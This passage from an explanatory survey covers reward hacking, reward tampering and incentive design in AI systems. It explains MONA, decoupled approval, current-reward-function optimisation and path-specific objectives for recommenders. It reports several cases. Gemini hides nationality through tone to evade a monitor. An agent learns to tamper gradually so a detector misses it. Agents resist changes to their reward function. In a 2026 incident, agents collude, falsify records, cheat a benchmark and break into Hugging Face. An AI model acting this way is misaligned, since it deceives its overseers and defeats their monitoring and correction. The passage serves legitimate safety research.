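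The penalty might have to be severe. If the true model has a thousandth of the prior weight of all models that use the same amount of memory, and β is one in a million, then the true model outweighs all the larger models together by about 1,000 to 1. The proof then limits the chance that the agent keeps returning to larger models to about 1 in 1,000. A complete model of the real world would have a far smaller share of the prior weight, so β would have to be far smaller too. But a smaller β also tends to reduce the true model's prior weight, which weakens the limit on how often the agent needs its mentor.

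| Assumption | Weak point |
|---|---|
| No information leaves the room during an episode | The proposed room has a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them, and blocks only the known ways for information to escape |
| The true world and the mentor's policy are among the models that the agent considers | The agent would have to simulate the whole world many times over, which no computer can do |
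| Accurate models that are not benign use more memory | The evidence is indirect |
| Nobody tampers with the computer | An agent planning with a model that is not benign might try to bring this about |

The argument depends mostly on the memory assumption. To test it, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten control tasks from a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each. The networks for larger tasks were generally wider. For example, a pendulum task with 3 state variables needed a layer of 8 units, while a walking task with 24 variables needed 1,600. But an easier walking task, also with 24 variables, needed only 400, so width depends on more than the number of variables. The widths also reflect what programmers happened to choose. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing a small environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be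 a closer test. Even that would not settle whether the assumption is true, because it must hold for every accurate model, including one that saves memory elsewhere.

The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent behaves before it settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, especially if the mentor demonstrates it, but their argument for it is only informal.

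### Approval in place of later rewards

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method that can be used with existing systems. It moves the cut-off from the end of the episode to the end of each step. As the earlier analysis of its diagram showed, the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards. An overseer's approval, which estimates how useful the step will be later, replaces the later rewards.

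If gaining an outside advantage reduces the agent's reward by 1 now, an agent trained with MONA pursues it only if the overseer adds more than 1 in approval. The overseer might add 10 if they expect an honest benefit of that size, but would add nothing if they saw no merit in it. The agent can therefore make only those long-term investments that the overseer understands and likes. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for example by making a poor action look good.

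The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several undesirable steps, none of which would have been enough alone. It does not prevent an agent from earning undeserved reward in a single step.

#### Experiments with language models

Two experiments trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the second step influence what the model learned to do in the first.

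In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Perfect tests received a reward of about 0.1, and a program that passed all of them received about 1, so a model trained on both steps could greatly increase its reward by writing easy tests. Across ten training runs, ordinary training produced easy tests and programs that scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced lower measured rewards and better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

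In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

In five runs of each method, both kinds of model learned to avoid the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. But the models with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these models' performance fell sharply, while the MONA models' performance stayed about the same. In one example, the model had learned to pass on a teacher's nationality through the tone of the text. She earned $61,468 and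 spent $61,113 a year. When she was listed as Welsh, the rewritten application included praise for her "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when she was listed as English, it included a warning that she had very little disposable income.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to hide information, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid nationality. They think the model tended not to mention it even before training.

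#### A longer task

The third experiment used a small grid world in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent gets more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, while one with a long enough horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon long enough for the task but too short for blocking the camera. They could find it because they knew what the cheating looked like, which the overseer of a more capable system might not know.

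#### When approval depends on results

An overseer might prefer to base approval on what happens next. To test this in the loan task, the researchers ran a frozen copy of a decision-making model on each rewritten application and used the result as the approval. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to it.

This is because, once approval depends on the later decision, the diagram has a path from the rewriting step through that decision to the utility, even though the agent is still trained one step at a time. To avoid creating this path, the overseer must judge whether a plan seems good without observing its results. Asking better forecasters does not necessarily help, because traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick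 without understanding it.

*MONA* also reports an inconclusive experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. With that training, the agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding signals in their bids, but ended up bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a short horizon prevents collusion.

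Other researchers can repeat the grid-world experiment using published code. The language-model experiments are harder to reproduce exactly because some details of the training procedure are proprietary.

### What a short horizon gives up

Cutting off later rewards removes the incentive for useful investments as well as harmful ones. An agent that considers only the current episode has no incentive to write documentation that would save 10 hours next week, or to gain an outside advantage worth the same amount. With BoMAI, the operator also has to judge each answer before leaving the room, so the reward can't depend on whether a treatment later works or a bridge stays up.

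MONA restores some of this value through approval. If the approval equals the value the best possible policy would obtain from the next state onwards, training one step at a time produces an optimal policy. If it equals the value an expert would obtain, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and can do better by improving on each of the expert's choices. These results assume perfect optimisation and exact approval, so they show what the method could achieve, not what an overseer with limited time would get from it.

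The loss is greatest where good strategies surprise people. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go, this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. But if the reward only roughly measures what people want, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer often cannot tell which.

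A designer can compromise by letting the agent count the rewards of the next few steps. But a longer horizon does not always increase the total reward. In one example in *MONA*, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that is better in the short term leads to a lower total. A short horizon also cannot guarantee safety. If preparing for a harmful plan brings immediate reward, the agent may complete the preparation by accident and then find the rest of the plan within its horizon.

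The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. An agent that writes a whole program in one step can hard-code the answers the tests expect, and MONA does not prevent this. Smaller steps are easier to check but require more judgements from the overseer. A model may also have acquired long-term goals before this training, and MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would add. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

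## Testing a reward-learning system for tampering

BoMAI might try to alter the reward stored in its computer's memory, and an agent trained with MONA might make a poor action look good to its overseer. Either agent would earn more reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes two kinds: reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward's definition, and reward tampering, in which it changes the process that determines the reward. For example, a program that hard-codes the answers its tests expect is gaming the reward, while one that edits the tests is tampering with it.

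### Three routes to the reward

An agent can tamper with the reward function, with the input to that function, or with the feedback from which the system learns it. Simplified to a single action, the diagrams look like this:

```
A. The reward function

[Action] ----> (State) ----------------> <Reward>
    |                                       ^
    `--------> (Reward function) -----------'

B. The input to the reward function

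[Action] ----> (State) ----> (Observation) ----> <Reward>
    |                              ^
    `--------> (Camera) -----------'

C. The feedback

(Preferences) ----> (Feedback) ----> (Reward function) ----> <Reward>
                        ^                                       ^
                        |                                       |
                    [Action] -----------> (State) --------------'
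```

Everitt and Hutter illustrate them with a robot in a small grid world. The robot earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. In diagram A, two squares of the grid hold the numbers that set these rewards, and the robot flips a number between 1 and −1 by stepping on its square. It earns the most by making rocks count as 1 and filling the goal area with rocks and diamonds. In diagram B, a robot could glue a picture in front of its camera so that the task appears complete.

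In diagram C, the robot does not know what its user wants. It can ask an expert, who reports the user's preferences correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and the user values each at 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the robot asks the expert, it brings only the items worth 1 and earns 1 on average. If it asks the fool and believes him, it brings both items and earns 2, although their average value to the user is 0.

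In each of the three diagrams, a path runs from the action to the reward through the variable that the agent could tamper with, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that variable. Another path runs through the state of the world, which is how the user wants the agent to earn its reward. The modeller has to decide which path is legitimate, because the arrows do not show this. Whether tampering would increase the agent's reward also depends on the numerical values in the model. For instance, if the reward function already gave every state the maximum reward, changing it would gain the agent nothing.

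An engineer could try to lock the reward function away or encrypt it. Everitt and Hutter do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they look for objectives that remove the incentive to tamper with it.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Suppose an agent has ten steps and earns 1 for each step it spends doing its task, for a total of 10. It can instead spend the first step changing its reward function so that each of the remaining nine steps earns 5, for a total of 45. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will make the change.

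The gain from tampering disappears if the agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function. That function gives each step of work a reward of 1, so the nine steps after the change are worth at most 9, and working without tampering is better. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this remedy in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own source code, and Everitt and Hutter call it current-reward-function optimisation. In diagram A, it replaces the later reward function with the one that existed before the action. The action cannot affect that earlier function, so the path through the reward function is gone.

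The agent must be able to use the reward function to score imagined states. This is often practical, because the reward function is usually a computer program. A model that predicts rewards from experience is not a safe substitute. If the robot accidentally steps on the squares that hold the reward numbers, an accurate model will learn that doing so can raise the reward, and the robot may then plan to do it again.

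#### Resisting a change and ignoring it

An agent that evaluates the future with its current reward function must also predict what it will do if that function changes. Suppose an engineer will replace the function after three steps, and the agent will then do different work that earns 0 under the original function. The agent can spend one step preventing the replacement.

| Agent's assumption about its later actions | Expected total if it allows the change | Expected total if it prevents the change | Choice |
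|---|---|---|---|
| They will serve the new function | 3 | 9 | Prevent it |
| They will serve the present function | 10 | 9 | Allow it |

Everitt and Hutter call the agent in the first row TI-considering and the other TI-ignoring. TI stands for time inconsistency, which an agent has when its goals change. The TI-considering agent's diagram has a path from its present action through the later reward function, its later action and the later state to the reward. This path represents Omohundro's argument that agents have an incentive to preserve their goals. It gives the agent a reason to protect its reward function from accidents and attackers, but also from its designers.

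The TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will always pursue its present goal. In the diagram it plans with, the later reward function is not useful information for choosing the later action, so pruning removes that information link and the incentive disappears. This assumption is false whenever someone changes the reward function, so a modeller needs one diagram for the real situation and another for the agent's plan.

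This indifference has two drawbacks. The TI-ignoring robot will walk across the squares that hold its reward numbers if that is the shortest route, even if this reverses its goal. Like an agent with utility indifference, it also has no reason to keep itself correctable. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that starts a diamond-making process nobody can stop, even though the agent predicts that its user wants only a million diamonds.

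When the reward function comes from feedback, the TI-considering agent behaves worse. Everitt and Hutter describe a version of the grid world in which the expert and the fool both chase the robot. A TI-considering robot runs from both of them to keep its current reward function. If one of them catches it and changes that function, it stops avoiding that person but still runs from the other. A TI-ignoring robot neither runs from them nor looks for the expert, so what it learns depends on whom it happens to meet.

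### Direct learning and counterfactual reward

The designer can give an agent a reason to seek good feedback by making the reward depend directly on the user's preferences, so that feedback is only evidence about those preferences. Everitt and Hutter call this direct learning, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is an example.

```
(Preferences) ---------------------------------------> <Reward>
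      |                                                   ^
      v                                                   |
 (Feedback) - - > [Later action] ----> (Later state) -----'
      ^
      |
[First action]
```

The feedback affects the reward only through the agent's own later action. The agent's only reason to influence it is therefore to make it more informative. (The diagram still admits an instrumental control incentive on the feedback if the modeller treats the later action as a chance node. Everitt and Hutter do not count this as an incentive to tamper, because it concerns information.)

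A robot that knows the fool approves of everything learns nothing from his approval. It still believes each item is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, so it expects to earn 0 by asking him and 1 by asking the expert. More generally, such an agent cannot plan to move its beliefs in a chosen direction, because the beliefs it might hold after seeing the evidence average out to its present belief.

This depends on the agent having an accurate model of how feedback relates to preferences, including how its own actions might distort the feedback. The agent cannot learn this model from data because it never observes the preferences, so the designer has to specify it. If the designer wrongly specifies that the fool is reliable, the robot will treat his approval as evidence that the user wants rocks. The agent that always subtracted one from its operator's number had the same kind of mistaken model.

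Counterfactual reward uses the feedback that the user would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent infers the user's preferences from what actually happens, works out what feedback the safe policy would have produced, and converts that feedback into a reward function for scoring the real outcomes. If the safe policy is to ask the expert, a robot that visits the fool is still scored by the reward function that the expert's answer would have produced. The robot has no incentive to influence the fool, but it may have an incentive to find out what the expert would have said.

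The designer can keep an ordinary reward model and choose a safe policy under which the feedback is trustworthy. But the agent needs a causal model that supports the counterfactual, and as Carey's garden example showed, models that fit the same data can disagree about counterfactuals. A very cautious safe policy may also produce little feedback about the situations the agent actually meets.

To discourage input tampering, the designer can apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that remembers gluing a picture to its camera should not conclude that the goal area is full of diamonds. The agent also evaluates each plan with its current model of the world, so it gains nothing by corrupting its future beliefs. This approach requires a reward function that can interpret the agent's internal representation, which engineers could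 achieve, for example, by training the function on that representation.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

A path from an agent's actions to its learned reward function means that the agent may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes influence that changes the expected result from influence that does not.

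They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function after every complete history of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule links each possible environment to reward functions, or to probabilities over them, and the agent's experience only helps it infer which environment it is in. It is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows:

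```
sum over histories h of  P(h | policy) × E[reward function | h]
```

This average must not depend on the policy, either at the start or from any later point. If it does, the process is riggable.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because the banker's is easier to satisfy.

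| What the child knows about the parents | Learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent, and each is equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child only discovers a fact that was already settled. If they answer independently, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot change the goal on average. But sometimes the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The goal then depends on which parent the child asks, so no fixed rule can link that environment to a goal, and the process is influenceable. A child who knows that the parents disagree in this way can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

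#### The theorem linking the two properties

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because beliefs about the environment average out to the same starting belief under any policy. Not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that each one has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments. The two processes give the same predictions about observations and the same expected reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is optimal for both.

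When the parents' answers are independent, the counterpart mixes the rewards for the two goals. If both parents would say banker, the reward is 3/2 of the banker's reward minus 1/2 of the doctor's, and the reverse if both would say doctor. If they would disagree, it is the average of the two. When the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to say either, so the reward averages out to the banker's reward.

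The theorem offers limited reassurance, because nobody chose those mixed goals. Armstrong and colleagues give an example of an unriggable process that still goes badly wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Either way, the chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap and then loses on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

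#### Choosing what is worse under every reward

Riggable processes can lead to stranger choices. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either goal.

| Choice | Banker's reward | Doctor's reward | Goal the child adopts | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
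| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because it scores each choice by the goal it will have afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never chooses an option that is certain to be worse than another under every candidate reward function. They also prove that, for any riggable process, one can replace the candidate reward functions with others that mix in the same way, so that the optimal agent does choose such an option.

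They also trained agents on a grid world version of the problem. An agent could collect money, which gives a reward of 10 under the banker's goal, or a stethoscope, which gives 1 under the doctor's. Each turn reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent gave both goals equal weight. The counterfactual agent instead used the goal the mother would have stated, and the last two columns show both agents' scores under that goal.

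| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Its expected score by its own learned goal | Its actual result | Counterfactual agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, although the answer is certain | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

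Because the comparison assumes the mother's answer is correct, it favours the counterfactual agent. It is more useful for showing how agents can fail. The standard agent asked a pointless question in one case and chose not to learn in another.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so preventing rigging conflicts with keeping systems open to correction. To make the process uninfluenceable, a designer must decide in advance what counts as evidence about the goal, including what it means to "ask a parent". Any mistake in that definition then becomes harder to correct.

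### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), describes an early attempt to remove the incentive to tamper in neural-network agents. Like MONA, the method trains each step separately on an overseer's approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer to rate the other, and is trained only on that rating.

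Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. An agent that receives ratings of the actions it carries out gets 1 for work and 10 for tampering. With decoupling, if the policy tampers with probability p, the average ratings are:

```
query about work:        1 + 10p
query about tampering:   0 + 10p
```

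Work is ahead by 1 for every value of p, so training favours it. The proof uses the same cancellation, since a bonus that is independent of the query has the same average for every query.

This argument holds only if tampering raises all ratings equally. If an agent instead persuades its overseer to give 10 extra points only to tampering, the average ratings are 1 for work and 10p for tampering, so training favours tampering once p exceeds 0.1. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption violate their assumption.

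The result also depends on the learning algorithm. In the example, the average rating of the whole policy is 1 + 9p, which is highest when the agent always tampers. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies, would therefore favour tampering even with decoupled ratings. Uesato and colleagues found that their version of Q-learning could also converge on tampering, with the same feedback, if they left out a correction for how often the agent requested feedback on each action. A diagram of the objective alone would not show these differences between algorithms.

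The test used a three-dimensional world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could corrupt the feedback by moving the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
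| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its rate of 6 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how often agents disturbed them by accident. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came with the switch to step-by-step approval, and decoupling lowered the rate by a further 12 to 14 percentage points. The agents trained on ordinary approval tampered with the blocks when they came across them during the task, but did not go looking for them.

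The simulated overseer was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so it was much better informed than most human overseers would be. The results are also averages over only two training runs. The detector reliably caught tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent trained with it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes, which is a reason for caution about relying on monitors.

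### Reward hacking by language models

The MONA experiments provide controlled evidence of reward hacking in a language model. More recent evidence comes from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

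*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share.

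The agents' behaviour included both kinds of reward hacking. They worked out how the benchmark generated its answers, which is reward gaming because it exploits a flaw without changing the scoring. They also tried to manipulate the scorer, which is attempted reward function tampering, and to falsify the records of their actions that they believed the scorer would use, which is attempted input tampering. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained deliberately false outputs, though the ones the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice.

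#### What the incentives explain

A system that tries to get a high score can gain from controlling the scorer, because a path runs from its actions through the scorer to the score. It can also gain from information about the scorer. For example, if the system has obtained an answer by cheating, knowing whether the scorer will accept it would help the system decide whether to submit that answer or look for another. This value of information helps explain why a system would investigate a scorer even before it could change the scorer.

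Greenblatt also reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This fits the incentive analysis if the agents cared about an automatic score that did not depend on human judgement. The finding would not be reassuring about a system rewarded by human ratings, because such a system could raise its reward by influencing the raters.

#### What needs another explanation

The agents believed that the scorer could fail them for clearly obtaining an answer by cheating, but it had no such rule. A correct diagram of the benchmark would therefore have no path from the records of cheating to the score, and would show that falsifying those records could not raise it. The agents tried to falsify them anyway, and a modeller would have needed a diagram of the agents' beliefs to predict this, as in the analysis of intent.

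Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. An agent that maximised only its own score would have had no reason to do this. The sacrifice could be worthwhile if we treat the whole group as a single agent with a shared objective. Alternatively, training may have taught the agents to cooperate in this way. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, but the investigation covered almost exclusively the week from 7 to 13 July. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

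Of the two models involved, an internal model that the investigators call "highly persistent" was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent. The same diagram of the benchmark applies to both. The difference could reflect their training or how many agents ran on each model, so the 5 per cent does not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to cheat.

Written reasoning is useful evidence of why an agent acted, but it does not prove that the stated reason caused the action. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what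 it did to avoid detection. These grades help compare incidents, but two agents with the same grades could have different objectives.

Training can also produce behaviour that the present task does not reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) cites evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one environment generalises to broader misalignment. If so, a system could tamper even where a correct diagram shows it would gain nothing by doing so, and an engineer looking for the cause would need to diagram its training environments.

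## Changing the objective to remove an incentive

Designers can change a system's objective when a diagram shows that the system could gain by influencing something it should leave alone. For example, the diagram for the recommender rewarded for clicks admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

Suppose the recommender shows a user 100 posts, either all neutral or all provocative. She clicks on 60 per cent of neutral posts. She clicks on 50 per cent of the first 20 provocative posts, but these shift her opinions, and she then clicks on 90 per cent of the rest. Neutral posts get 60 clicks on average, and provocative posts get 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.9, or 82. If she kept her original opinions, provocative posts would get 50, so they get more clicks than neutral posts only because they change her opinions.

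A recommender that planned for 26 posts or fewer would stay neutral, because by then the reward gained from the shift would not have made up for the reward lost in causing it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general result for models in which an action can permanently change a user's preferences. If the changed user yields a higher average reward per step than the unchanged user could, an agent rewarded according to her reactions at each moment has an incentive to change her, provided it plans far enough ahead. A short horizon is not a reliable remedy, though. A recommender that looks only one step ahead may show clickbait, because the harm from lost trust comes later.

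### User tampering in a simulation

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define user tampering as manipulating users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. Their diagram includes the user's opinions, which the system never observes directly. To show why the diagram needs this variable, they imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

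By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced had recommendations not changed users' opinions.

To see whether ordinary training leads to this, they simulated sessions of 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This rule simplifies research findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

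A recommender trained with Q-learning spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, although she rarely clicked on them. In the second half it recommended articles from her own side, which she was now more likely to click on. It did the same with partisan users it had not been trained on. With centrist users, whose opinions it could not change, it recommended what they already liked.

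This sacrifice can increase total clicks. If eight opposing articles raised the strongly left-wing user's click rate from 40 to 75 per cent, the system would lose 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks while showing them and gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 over the second half. But a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then kept to the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Training settled on manipulation even though it had little advantage over this alternative. The result shows that a learning system can find an opportunity to gain clicks through manipulation where one exists, but it is weak evidence of how often real platforms offer one, since Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into their simulated users.

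They also argue that most remedies for reward tampering do not transfer to this problem, because the recommender changes the user, who is part of its environment, rather than its reward function. Everitt and Hutter's versions of direct learning and counterfactual reward assume that the user's true preferences do not affect what happens next in the environment, but a recommender's user clicks according to her preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans see more promise in rewarding the system according to a stored model of her preferences, but worry that such a system would neglect an interest she later developed on her own.

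### Scoring posts by opinions they did not change

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a repair that allows for users whose opinions affect the rest of the environment. A path-specific objective counts the effects of a decision on utility except those that pass through a delicate variable. For the recommender, the procedure has four steps:

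1. Name the delicate variable, in this case the user's opinions. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.
2. Choose a baseline, such as a feed of neutral posts.
3. Work out what the user's opinions would have been under the baseline, and then how often someone with those opinions would click on the posts the system actually chose.
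4. Train the system on these hypothetical clicks instead of the real ones.

The third step uses a nested counterfactual, because it changes the opinions but not the posts:

```
true clicks          =  clicks(chosen posts, opinions after chosen posts)
hypothetical clicks  =  clicks(chosen posts, opinions after baseline posts)
```

In the new diagram, no path runs from the posts through the user's influenced opinions to the utility:

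```
(Baseline posts) ---> (Baseline opinions) ----> <Hypothetical clicks>
                               ^                          ^
                               |                          |
                      (Original opinions)                 |
                               |                          |
                               v                          |
                     (Influenced opinions) <------ [Posts to show]
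```

The diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. The click rates determine whether the recommender behaves differently. The table compares the original example with one in which users click on 70 per cent of provocative posts before their opinions shift.

| Initial click rate for provocative posts | Posts shown | True clicks | Hypothetical clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
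| 0.5 | Neutral | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | Provocative | 82 | 50 |
| 0.7 | Neutral | 60 | 60 |
| 0.7 | Provocative | 86 | 70 |

At 0.5, neutral posts score best under the new objective. At 0.7, provocative posts score best under both objectives and shift the user's opinions just as much as before. The shift is now a side effect, since the system would choose the same posts for a user whose opinions never changed. The new objective therefore removes the instrumental control incentive but not the impact incentive.

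Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, they suggest, because most people already face influences from many directions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) also gives some reason for hope, noting that some users deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their preferences and that some psychological models predict opinions will drift back after a temporary change. These are reasons to test for stability, but they don't show that a particular platform has it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that stability is hard to prove, although a single example can disprove it.

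#### Three kinds of baseline

The designer can define the baseline in three ways.

| Baseline | Opinions used for scoring | When it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those that would result from a trusted policy, such as a neutral feed | Designers can simulate how users respond to that policy |
| State | Those predicted by a rule for how opinions usually develop | Designers know the usual course of change |
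| Fixed | Those the user holds at the start | Designers can record them and expect little change |

In each case, the baseline must not depend on the posts that the system is choosing; otherwise, the path through opinions returns. Kenton and colleagues' objection to click predictions fitted to past data applies here too, because the average click rate in past sessions would give provocative posts a score of 82. Engineers could instead use the click rate for the first 20 posts. Over longer periods, no experiment can in general determine the hypothetical clicks, so engineers need a simulation or further assumptions about how users change.

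Several remedies from earlier sections follow the same pattern. Counterfactual reward uses a policy baseline for the feedback, current-reward-function optimisation uses a fixed baseline for the reward function, and causal indifference fixes the shutdown request.

#### Experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short route, while an agent trained as though he will stay on the path takes the long one. If he ends up in the river by accident, the agent trained this way takes the short route, because it plans from his current position.

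If engineers renewed a recommender's fixed baseline at each visit, the recommender would also adapt to a user who had changed her own mind, which addresses the worry about outdated preferences. But the side effects of one visit would become the starting point for the next, so small shifts could accumulate.

Their second test used a simulated platform with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. A population of neural networks learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. The researchers changed only the score that decided which networks to copy. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a platform may fairly win loyalty through good service.

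Across 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline slowed preference drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing how loyalty developed. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others, and none added more than 15 per cent to training time. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics repeatedly, which on this platform changes their preferences whether or not the system gains from it. The simulated preferences were therefore unstable, and changing the objective could only reduce the harm.

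### Estimating how preferences would have moved

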